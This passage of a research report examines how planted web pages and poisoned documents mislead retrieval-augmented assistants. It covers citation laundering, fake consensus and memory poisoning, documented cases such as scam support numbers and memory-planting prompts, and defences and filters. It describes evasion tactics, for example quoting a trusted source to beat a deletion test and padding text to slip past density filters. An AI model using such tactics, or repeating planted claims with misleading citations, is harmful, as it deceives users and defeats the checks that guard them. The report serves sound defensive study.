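Q is the question, S is the set of sources, and p is the probability the model gives to each possible output. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The calculation leaves out the citation labels. Guo defines a "causal citation gap" as the largest Δ minus the Δ of the cited source. The gap is zero when the model cited the source that influenced it most.

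A narrower test measures only how much less likely the wrong answer becomes when a source is removed. Guo ran it on 20 successful attacks for each of five versions of the attack. Removing the attacker's source had the largest effect every time, and on average made the wrong answer roughly 50 to 120 times less likely. Removing a genuine source made almost no difference. The paper presents this as proof that the planted source caused the wrong answer in every measured case, but the table for this test doesn't include the strongest version, which produced the 68% figure.

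For that version, Guo reports the broader measure, and the result is less clear. Of the 13 laundered answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attacker's source had the most influence in 5 and the cited source in 7. Guo treats the 7 as honest citations and lowers the laundering rate from 13% to 5%. The 5% figure seems too low, because the benchmark selected trusted sources that contained no evidence for the wrong answer. The broader measure responds to any change in the output, so a trusted source could score highly by affecting the rest of the answer while the false claim came from the attacker's source.

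### Why checking the cited page is not enough

A buyer who opened the auditor's report would see that it recorded a failure. Checking the cited page can therefore expose a laundered citation, but few readers check. *User First Intelligence* cites a 2025 finding by Chapekis and Lieb that people clicked a link in an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

Guo tried to automate the check by having another language model judge whether each cited source supported its claim. Only 2 of the 13 laundered answers passed, but the checker also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack, so a company using it would lose most of its good answers.

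A mismatch also doesn't show what caused it. The buyer would learn that the auditor's report didn't support the claim, but not which other file the claim came from. An ordinary citation error would produce the same mismatch. To remove the planted file, someone has to find out which source changed the answer.

A citation that matches its source can also mislead. If the assistant accurately cites the supplier's forged certificate, a check of the citation against the certificate will pass even though the answer is false. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews on health questions was unrelated to how well their sources supported their statements.

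### How the defence held up

Guo's defence applies the deletion test to every answer with a citation. If the gap exceeds a threshold set on clean answers, the system removes the most influential source and asks the model again. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this reduced laundering from 13% to 3% for the version with instructions, with false alarms on 6% of answers with citations. For the version without instructions, it caught 46% of laundered answers and reduced laundering from 13% to 7%, with a false alarm rate of 15%. Asking again recovered the correct answer in roughly 40% of flagged cases.

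An attacker who knew about the defence could partly evade it. Guo added a short quotation from the trusted source to the planted text, so that the trusted source actually influenced the output. Laundering rose from 13% to 21%, and 12% remained after the defence.

The defence also worked poorly on some models that cite often. Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini had large gaps between cited and influential sources even without an attack. A threshold high enough to allow for these gaps caught no laundering, while a threshold of zero caused false alarms on 28–45% of answers. The full test also takes a lot of computation for long research tasks, because it needs one run with all the sources and another for each source removed. A report based on 50 pages would need 51 runs.

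Removing one source at a time also works badly when several sources jointly determine an answer, as Guo acknowledges. If the supplier plants six pages that all report a pass, deleting any one leaves the other five, so the answer may hardly change and the test could show little influence for each page.

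## How does a false answer become what an organisation believes?

The supplier gains nothing until the company renews the contract. Suppose it posts a page on an open trade site saying that its factory passed the last safety audit, and the auditor's report ranks just below the retriever's cutoff. The claim passes through several hands before anyone signs, and each reader can learn less about its origin than the one before:

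| Step | What a reader can still learn about the source | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier posts the page | Anyone can post on the site, and the page names no auditor | The supplier's authorship, if it used another name |
| An assistant tells an analyst that the supplier passed | A link to the page | The open nature of the site, and any sign that the auditor's report exists |
| The analyst writes a memo recommending renewal | The analyst's name and the date | The link, and the assistant's part in the research |
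| The analyst saves the memo in the shared knowledge base | The purchasing team wrote it | Any sign that the analyst never saw an audit record |
| A second assistant "confirms" the pass for the manager | An internal memo and a trade site both report a pass | The fact that the memo came from the same page |
| The manager renews the contract and updates the supplier register | The result and the date | Every source |

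Nobody after the supplier lied. The analyst, who was the last person with a direct link to the page, did some research. The manager asked for a second opinion but received the first one again. The company now believes that the supplier passed, because its register records a pass and its staff act on that record.

### When every statement is true

The supplier could start this chain without writing anything false. It might post that auditors spent two days at the factory in March, that the factory holds a valid quality certificate (from a different inspection), and that two large customers renewed in April. Many readers would infer that the factory passed the safety audit, although the supplier never claimed it. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements paltering. Someone who checked each statement would find nothing wrong.

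Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether language models draw such conclusions. They took 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, three agents running on GPT-4.1-mini built a feed from factual material about the same event. A Writer chose facts that made the rumour plausible, an Editor split them into short posts and put them in order, and a Director checked the posts against the source records and asked for revisions. The posts could not state the rumour as fact.

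A second model then read the feed without knowing the rumour, and reported what it thought had happened and how confident it was. It was then shown the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it. In one case, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The model accepted that he was the first victim, although the feed did not give the order of the deaths.

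Each of 14 models judged every rumour five times. The average acceptance rate was 74.4% for the eight proprietary models and 70.3% for the six open-weight ones. The proprietary models were two versions of GPT-4o, three of GPT-4.1 and three of Claude Haiku (3, 3.5 and 4.5). The open-weight models were Qwen2.5 models and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with at most 14 billion parameters. All 14 are small or well behind the best models of late 2026.

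Further review helped little. Depending on the group of models, the acceptance rate was 59.6–75.0% when a majority of the five runs decided and 57.7–69.5% when a judge model read the original feed and all five reports. Voting reduces errors only if each voter is right more often than not. If five voters each had an independent 70% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority would accept it 84% of the time. The measured rates instead stayed close to those of single runs, which suggests that a model's five runs tended to accept the same rumours. Bara cites a 2004 result by Dietrich and List that even a large jury can go wrong when all its members rely on one body of evidence.

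The result may be less serious than it looks, for two reasons. The judge was a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have caught more errors. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so the rates measure how often models go beyond their evidence, which may differ from how often they are wrong.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that warns a model when a feed promotes a claim that no single post establishes. With this warning and a new option to answer "uncertain", four models made the right decision 5.6–29.0 percentage points more often. But the test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the models scored 68.3–76.8% in the setting where they did best. The monitor also found a directly supporting post for only 38.8% of the true claims, so it would cast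 doubt on many sound conclusions that combine several facts.

### Agents that go along with the majority

In some systems, several agents discuss a question until they agree. During the discussion, an agent that started with the right answer may abandon it. Ni and Zou (2026) asked in *Silent Dissent* whether such an agent's belief has changed or only its stated answer.

Ni and Zou used questions with a hidden middle step, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. The model has to work out "Spain", the premise, before it can answer "Madrid". It first answered alone. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model is poised to produce.

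The premise score in the table covers only the agents that gave in. It is the share of readings in which the original premise was among the top 100 candidates, minus the same share for an unrelated name.

| Model | Gave in | Premise score | Gave in with its first answer hidden | Premise score with its first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
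| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents that stated the majority's answer often still represented the premise behind their original answer. This held for all four models even when Ni and Zou hid the first answer, so the agents could work out the premise again from the question. Artificially strengthening the premise sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models (in up to 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% when strengthening an unrelated name), but not in the other two. Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it.

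When four agents end on the same answer, some may have started with a different one. A company could preserve that dissent by storing each agent's first answer, given before it reads the others. Keeping that answer in view made three of the models less likely to give in, but made Llama more likely to. Voting based on the agents' internal activity would not be better, because in the first round of free debates the majority of stated answers was at least as accurate.

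The experiment used only questions that the models could already answer, which covered 3–9% of the facts in the collection. An agent whose only reason for saying "failed" is a report it has just read might hold on to that premise either more or less firmly.

### People who count one source twice

The manager in the example treats the memo and the trade page as two sources. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) showed that people make this mistake even when they know exactly how the sources are related. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for better estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased guess. One group saw all four guesses. The other saw A's guess and three averages, each of A's guess and one other computer's.

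In one task the four guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's guess can recover the others (2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9). The best estimate was the average of the four original guesses:

(12 + 9 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 7.75

Someone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because A's guess would have a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

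Enke and Zimmermann scored each person on a scale from 0 (the best estimate) to 1 (the simple average). The median score was 0.68 for the 47 people who saw averages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw the original guesses. Most people either fully corrected for the overlap or ignored it. Higher pay barely helped, with a median of 0.65.

The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. The median score fell to 0.00 when people saw only two numbers, and the vast majority gave the right answer when they worked with both set-ups and could notice the difference. A label on the memo saying that it relies on the trade page might therefore help the manager considerably. Without one, the manager is worse off than the participants, who had a diagram of the sources and had to pass a test on it first. The participants' errors also tended to cancel out over many tasks because computer A was unbiased, whereas the supplier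 chooses what its page says.

### Who checks the answer?

The analyst could have stopped the error by opening the link, but readers of AI summaries rarely do. They also click less on other results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a Google AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

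Click rates are low partly because many questions are trivial and nobody needs to check the answers. People check chat assistants' answers somewhat more often. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of any system in the study. Users were still highly satisfied with systems whose references were less accurate.

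Suppose each reader of an answer opens its source 12% of the time. If three people independently read the assistant's answer with its link, the chance that at least one opens the source is 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. In the supplier's case only the analyst sees the link, so the chance stays at 12% however many approvers the process has.

People can also reject an answer because they doubt it, without opening anything. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people on this. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, and could always decline to answer. The questions were chosen so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. In the second study, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one:

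| | No AI, no stakes | AI available, no stakes | No AI, with stakes | AI available, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

When no money was at stake, access to an AI's wrong answers made people much less accurate and more than twice as confident. With money at stake, they consulted the AI less often and were more accurate, but they still did worse than people without AI. In another study, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% without stakes and from 39% to 7% with them.

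These experiments deliberately made the AI unreliable, so they measure how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often they get one. Deferring to an assistant that is usually right can be sensible. Answering film trivia for 10 cents is also a poor model of deciding on a supply contract, and a buyer can open the company's files. However, the drop in "I don't know" answers matters for the audit, because a buyer who admitted not knowing would have had a reason to look for the auditor's report.

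### Deleting the page is not enough

Suppose a colleague finally reads the auditor's report and gets the trade site to take the page down. The memo is still in the knowledge base, an agent may have stored the claim in memory, the register still records a pass, and the contract is still in force. The second assistant can go on confirming the pass from the memo alone. To repair the damage, the company would have to find:

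- other pages by the same author, and copies of the page in its search index
- answers that used the page, and the people who received them
- memos, summaries and memory entries that repeat the claim
- register entries, and any automated rules that read them
- decisions that relied on the claim, such as the renewal or a cut in inspections
- customers or partners who received the claim from the company

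Someone has to check whether each item has support that doesn't go back to the page. Software for this is older than language models. *TRACE* (2026) credits Doyle's 1979 work on truth-maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief and revise it when those reasons change.

When a source item is deleted, corrected or replaced, current memory systems for agents mostly keep using the items derived from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, made such changes in six systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. Their own method first withdraws everything derived from the bad source. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, tests the new versions, and returns an item to use only if the items it depends on have also passed.

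With a complete record of what came from what, this left no affected item in use, as the design guarantees. But much of the withdrawn material never came back. After a deletion, the method could restore only 22.4% of the items it tried to rebuild on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. It is also very sensitive to gaps in the record. An idealised calculation shows why. If d recorded links lead from the source to an item, and each is missing with probability p, the chance that the trail breaks somewhere is:

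1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

With d set to 19, this gives 9%, 17%, 32% and 62% when p is 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Zhao and colleagues found that 8.6%, 17.7%, 34.2% and 61.8% of affected items stayed in use at those rates. In the supplier's case, only five links separate the page from the contract, but people retype claims without recording anything. If each link had a 30% chance of being missing, the trail would break 83% of the time.

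A second method also repairs what an agent has already done. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (a different group from the one behind MemPoison), gave GPT-4o agents 150 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support that had failed because of false memories. Their method traces what depended on each false memory, keeps conclusions that have other support, and redoes only the steps that affect the answer. The last column multiplies the share of tasks fixed by the share of those that stayed fixed when the agent ran the request again:

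| Repair | Fixed the answer | Error came back | Model calls per task | Fixed and stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Trace, and redo only the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 | 63% |
| Trace, and redo most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 | 78% |

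Wang and colleagues emphasise the 85.3%, but in the last column their method does slightly worse than letting a language model decide. A company would probably care more about a lasting repair. The cost of 24 model calls would be trivial for a large contract.

The method starts from a list of the false memories, so someone must already have found them. Its removal of derived memories was also hardly tested, because 141 of 143 candidates counted as having other support. The check for other support is lenient because it accepts a single source outside the affected set, even a false memory that nobody has identified. If the supplier had planted six pages and the company had found one, the method could leave the false claim in place because the other five pages would count as support.

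When someone retracts a belief, *MemTX* (2026) revokes the beliefs that depended on it and sets aside the affected summaries. It marks reversible actions for compensation, but can only log irreversible ones, such as a refund that has gone through. Software can't take back a signed contract, so the company's lawyers would have to deal with the renewal.

### Didn't companies always have this problem?

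Staff lost track of sources and repeated rumours long before they had AI assistants, and Enke and Zimmermann's participants double counted evidence when no language model was involved. Better habits, such as putting a source on every line of the supplier register, would help whether or not staff use AI.

A company can now multiply one source much more easily than before. An analyst once had to write each new report, and readers could often recognise a colleague's borrowed argument. A system of agents can now summarise, translate and criticise the same page within minutes, then combine the results as if they were separate findings. Bara points out that the system itself makes these results depend on one source, so no attacker has to produce the copies.

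More frequent reuse also means more work when an error is discovered late. Suppose staff used to reuse a claim like this twice a week, and assistants now reuse it 20 times per working day. If the error takes 60 working days to surface, the company would have 1,200 uses to re-examine, 50 times the earlier 24, and the number of people who can judge an audit report has probably not grown in proportion.

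A false answer is easier to trace through software than through office conversation, because software can record what it read and wrote. If the company keeps these records, a search may find most of the 1,200 uses, whereas nobody can list every meeting in which the analyst mentioned the pass. The search would still miss the memo, because the analyst typed it by hand and saved it without a link.

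## Who does this outside the laboratory, and does it work?

The supplier and its audit are invented, but companies, fraudsters, protesters and propagandists have all planted text on the web that AI systems then read. News reports often treat these attempts as if they had all succeeded. Planting the text is an attempt. It has an effect if a system changes its answer because of the text, and it does harm if someone loses something by relying on that answer. In the supplier example, posting the false page is the attempt, the assistant's "yes" to the buyer is the effect, and an injury to a worker from one of the factory's unsafe parts would be the harm. In most real cases, the evidence is good for the attempt, weaker for the effect and very thin for the harm.

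### Companies that want a recommendation

In February 2026, Microsoft reported on web links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed such links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to make an assistant remember a company, usually as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries. Many were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

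All 31 were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive contained whole passages of marketing copy intended for the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools such as CiteMET, a software package that adds the buttons to a website.

Microsoft used a fictional website to show that one click could add a site to an assistant's stored list of trusted sources, so the method can work. But it didn't measure how well the prompts worked, and reported only that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Microsoft didn't say how many people clicked or identify any recommendation that changed. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong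 cloud provider, are hypothetical.

The figures show that ordinary businesses are trying the tactic, and they probably understate how many, because the researchers counted only links that appeared in email. Better evidence on whether the tactic changes actual answers comes from people who planted a claim to see what would happen.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved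 hot dog eating glory* that he had started from a tip that such manipulation was easy.

This is much stronger evidence of an effect than Microsoft's count. Nobody had made the claim before, so a system that repeated it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from Germain's page. But it is weak evidence about other topics. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for hot-dog-eating tech journalists, so the page had no real competition. A question about one supplier's audit might also have few competing pages on the open web, but the purchasing assistant can search the company's files too, and they contain the auditor's report.

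Later checks of the same claim were informal. On 24 February, The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. A day later, an anonymous reader commented under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) that an answer from xAI's Grok described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and the article as a deliberate fake. News coverage of the hoax was online by then, so Grok could find the correction as easily as the claim, and its answer doesn't show that it would have resisted the original page. A fair retest would need a new false claim that no journalist had yet exposed.

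### Google's response

Google reworded its spam policy three months later. The policy had defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's search systems into ranking content highly. As Search Engine Land documented, the definition now also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it added no new rules. According to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), Google also said, after a BBC investigation into misleading pages, that the wording clarified rules it already enforced.

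A site that breaks Google's policy can lose its place in search results. That threatens a company that plants false reviews on its own website, but it is less of a threat to someone who comments on a popular Reddit discussion, because Google is unlikely to remove Reddit from its results. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) makes this its main objection to the policy and cites the Cornell Tech experiments with edited forum pages. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers behind those experiments, told Indicator that an attack costs about two cents per run. Some subreddits are already taking countermeasures against the spam.

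In October 2026, Google also updated its advice to owners of sites where users can post. The advice now explicitly covers tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Google asks the owners of these platforms to help keep spam out, but they may gain little from doing so.

### False support numbers

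In a simpler use of planted text, fraudsters publish a telephone number as an airline's or a bank's support line and wait for an assistant to give it to a customer. In September 2026, the Israeli company Vigilance Security described a campaign of this kind, which it called Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the company's researchers detected active attacks using the names of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Chase and Airbnb.

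The attackers combine poisoned documents with a fake consensus by posting the same false contact details in PDFs, reviews, forum threads and imitation support pages. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that Ariel Simon of Vigilance told the trade publication Dark Reading that the attackers use university and government sites, forums and social networks. The phone numbers contain emojis and unusual characters that help them get past filters, but AI systems still read them as phone numbers. Archived copies can keep supplying the number after a site deletes the original post.

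The figure of 374 counts the brands the attackers impersonated, not the times an assistant gave out one of their numbers. IlSoftware.it also cautions that the count is the security company's own and that nobody has independently measured the campaign.

Vigilance reported its findings, with documented examples, to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one request to the next.

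That variation makes a problem harder to confirm without making it harmless. Suppose an assistant gives the scammer's number in 5% of its answers to a question. The chance that ten independent retests all miss it is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An engineer who tried the question ten times would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. If 100,000 customers asked, about 5,000 would receive the false number. A company investigating such a report would need to repeat the question many times, or check whether the false number appears in the retrieved pages.

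An earlier press release from the security firm Aurascape, *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack* (carried by AM 920 The Answer), gives specific answers from the same type of fraud. An assistant presented a scam call centre's number as the official Emirates reservations line, then gave the same number for British Airways. A model that was inventing numbers would be very unlikely to produce the same one for two airlines, so this points to a planted source. Google's AI Overviews also displayed several false Emirates numbers. Gizmodo notes that fraudsters had planted such numbers in ordinary search results for years.

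### What the victims lost

Harm is harder to document, since researchers see the planted page and the AI's answer but rarely the customer. Vigilance's researchers called some of the phone numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or bank account, and could then ask about card details. Globes describes call centres that charge far more than the official price. The calls show a real danger, but the number of victims is unknown.

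A few reports do mention losses. An entry in the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) says that people lost money or found unauthorised charges after calling numbers from AI Overviews, but an AI system wrote that summary from news coverage, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. Tech Edition (2025) describes a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after he searched Google for the call centre of Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company. Google searches return ordinary links as well as AI answers, so his loss doesn't show that an AI answer misled him.

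Swiggy has no official customer telephone line, so any number presented as one is false. A similar gap helped criminals who copied the website of the British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley. The company went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, no longer ran a separate site for the brand. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that ChatGPT's shopping results then included links to cloned sites, which took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. OpenAI removed the sites from its search index. The report doesn't identify any shopper who reached a clone through ChatGPT and lost money.

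Whoever made these clones may not have been targeting AI systems, since the clones would also deceive people who came from an ordinary search engine. The customer is harmed either way, but counting every victim who came through AI search would overstate the additional harm it causes, because some would have found the same false page anyway.

### Protest on Reddit

Some people plant false claims because they object to AI companies. The Reddit group r/poison, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026). Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. For a time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo gave this answer when users asked whether the president was dead.

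The post claimed that the vice-president was 205 years old and had infected Trump by biting him. The summary kept the death, the date and the disease, but left out the absurd details that would have made the joke obvious to a reader. DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the answer since, and Gray reports no harm from the error.

Even a heavily covered person can be vulnerable, because there can be questions about them that no reliable page directly answers. Few people receive more coverage than a sitting president, but journalists who write about what he did on a given day seldom add that he is alive, and before this hoax nobody had a reason to deny that he had rabies.

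The number of followers is a poor measure of the attack's strength, because many may only be watching. Reddit told Gray that recent improvements to its detection had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. Those are the company's own figures for spam in general, so they don't measure how many attempts to mislead AI systems got through.

Another group, r/PoisonFountain, aims to poison training data. According to bubbles.town, it wants to feed a terabyte of worthless data per day to the programs that collect training material. Because the two groups have different targets, success for one would be poor evidence that the other's method works.

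Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that poisoning and a company's campaign to appear in AI answers can be functionally the same. The protesters wanted people to notice, but a company that planted a flattering false claim about itself would want the answer to look like any other recommendation. The most successful commercial cases may therefore be the hardest to find.

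### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a Russia-backed group of websites that published more than 3.6 million stories in 2024, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In Vinci's *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, a former CIA officer describes the network's goal as influencing models such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The volume of stories alone doesn't establish that goal, because a propaganda network might publish that much to reach search users or make its claims look popular.

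In 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported their own audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In that audit, chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, often with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers attributed these references mainly to data voids, topics where a search finds little reliable coverage.

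Part of the difference comes from what the auditors asked. NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions that assumed the false claim was true, and requests of the kind that someone trying to produce disinformation might make. If wⱼ is the share of prompts of type j, and rⱼ is how often a chatbot repeats the claim in response to that type, the measured rate is:

M = Σ wⱼ · rⱼ, summed over every type of prompt

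The same chatbot can therefore get very different scores. These figures are invented to show how much the mix matters:

| Type of prompt | How often the chatbot repeats the claim | Share of prompts in an audit | Share of prompts from ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | one third | 98% |
| Leading question | 20% | one third | 1% |
| Request for an article that treats the claim as true | 60% | one third | 1% |
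| Measured rate | | 28% | 5.7% |

An audit can reasonably use many hostile requests, to test whether a chatbot would help a propagandist, or mostly neutral ones, to come closer to what a curious reader would see. If a third of the answers in an audit with many hostile requests are false, that doesn't mean a third of readers' questions get a false answer. The choice of claims also affects the result, because a search engine will return the network's pages more often for a claim that appears almost nowhere else than for one that major newspapers have refuted.

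The two audits also used different chatbots and scoring, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. For example, citing a Pravda page to reject it counts as a reference but not as a repeated falsehood.

Neither percentage shows how many of the answers the network caused. A chatbot could have taken the same claims from Russian state media or social media users. Germain avoided this problem because his claim had one origin. An audit of the Pravda network could avoid it too by using claims that appear only on the network's sites, or by comparing answers with and without those sites in the search results.

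Both explanations can also apply to the same case. Germain deliberately manipulated several chatbots, and he succeeded because he was filling a data void. A propagandist could do the same. If voids are the main problem, though, blocking one network would help less than publishing reliable pages on neglected questions, because other false pages could replace the blocked ones.

A 2026 operation based in Iran instead placed nearly 100 articles about the US–Iran conflict in about a dozen real publications, under seven invented journalists' names, according to an OpenAI report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*. One article reached a Florida newspaper through a syndication service the paper had used for years. The operation aimed the articles at human readers, and Digital Trends doesn't mention any effect on AI answers.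 But a retriever that favours established newspapers would give such an article an advantage over one on an unknown website.

### What these cases leave out

Demonstrations work best on subjects that hardly anyone has written about, and honest experimenters have good reason to choose them, since a joke about hot dogs misleads nobody about anything important. The results are therefore little help in estimating how often an assistant would believe a planted page over several good sources. The purchasing team would need to know that, because its assistant can read both the supplier's page and the auditor's report.

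People also mostly report the attempts that worked. A marketer whose false page never appeared in an answer has no success to report, and an investigator who tries many questions will publish the ones that produced a false phone number. Suppose an assistant gives a false number for 2% of questions about support lines. If the answers are independent, someone who asks 100 such questions has an 87% chance of getting at least one false number. A screenshot of it would be genuine, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the rate was 2% or 80%.

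Many of the reports come from companies that benefit if customers take the threat seriously. Vigilance and Aurascape are security firms, and Ask Silver, which found the cloned shops, checks suspected scams. Microsoft recommends its own security products for finding the links it describes. These companies have a reason to emphasise how many brands were affected rather than how many attacks failed. That doesn't make their evidence false, and outsiders can check a false number or a hidden prompt. Google and OpenAI have an incentive to play the threat down, and they hold the search logs that could show how often customers received a planted number.

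## Can a system filter out or outvote poisoned text?

The purchasing team can't stop the supplier from posting false pages, but it can check what the retriever returns before the model answers. A filter discards suspicious documents. A voting system has the model answer from each document separately, then combines the answers. A corroboration score favours sources whose claims other sources support.

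Each method relies on some difference between planted and genuine text, which an attacker can try to remove. Xu and colleagues found that many defences are designed to catch poisoned text that looks odd or stands apart from other documents, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus. Nearly half of the attack papers they classify describe attacks that aim at a general effect, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers deal mainly with such attacks.

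### Unusual overlap with the question

A text written for PoisonedRAG has to match the question and push one answer, so it is often packed with words from both. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter called FilterRAG on this pattern. For each fetched text, a small language model answers the question from that text alone. The filter then calculates:

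density = (occurrences of words similar to those in the question or answer) / (number of different words in the text)

It discards any text with a density of 0.2 or more. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, feeds the density and three other measures, including perplexity, to a trained classifier.

With GPT-4o, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 83–93% to 3–9%, close to the 2–9% of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer without any attack. The system answered 77–84% of questions correctly, compared with 83–91% when the corpus was clean. In the paper's main results, ML-FilterRAG's loss of accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 12.4 percentage points, with the largest loss for LLaMA-3 on HotpotQA. The paper's conclusion, however, gives the loss of performance as "up to 0.2%".

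The cutoff matters a great deal. These are FilterRAG's results with GPT-4 on MS-MARCO:

| Density cutoff | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

A stricter cutoff blocks more planted texts but removes more genuine ones. The test was also simpler than real use, because the filter always received two planted texts and two genuine ones, and the model needed two texts.

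Edemacu and colleagues tested the rule only against PoisonedRAG. An attacker who knew the rule could lower the density by putting the claim in a longer text with a wider vocabulary. The comments that the Cornell Tech group added to long Reddit threads already have this form. The rule might also reject a genuine one-line certificate because it contains little except the answer.

### Three checks in a row

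In September 2026, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three checks on the 50 documents that the retriever ranks highest:

- **Position:** A second embedding model sorts the documents into three clusters, and the system keeps the largest.
- **Overlap:** The system drops a document if its first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question.
- **Consistency:** A language model answers the question from its own knowledge. It drops documents that strongly contradict this answer, unless they show evidence of a genuine update. If it is unsure, it keeps the document.

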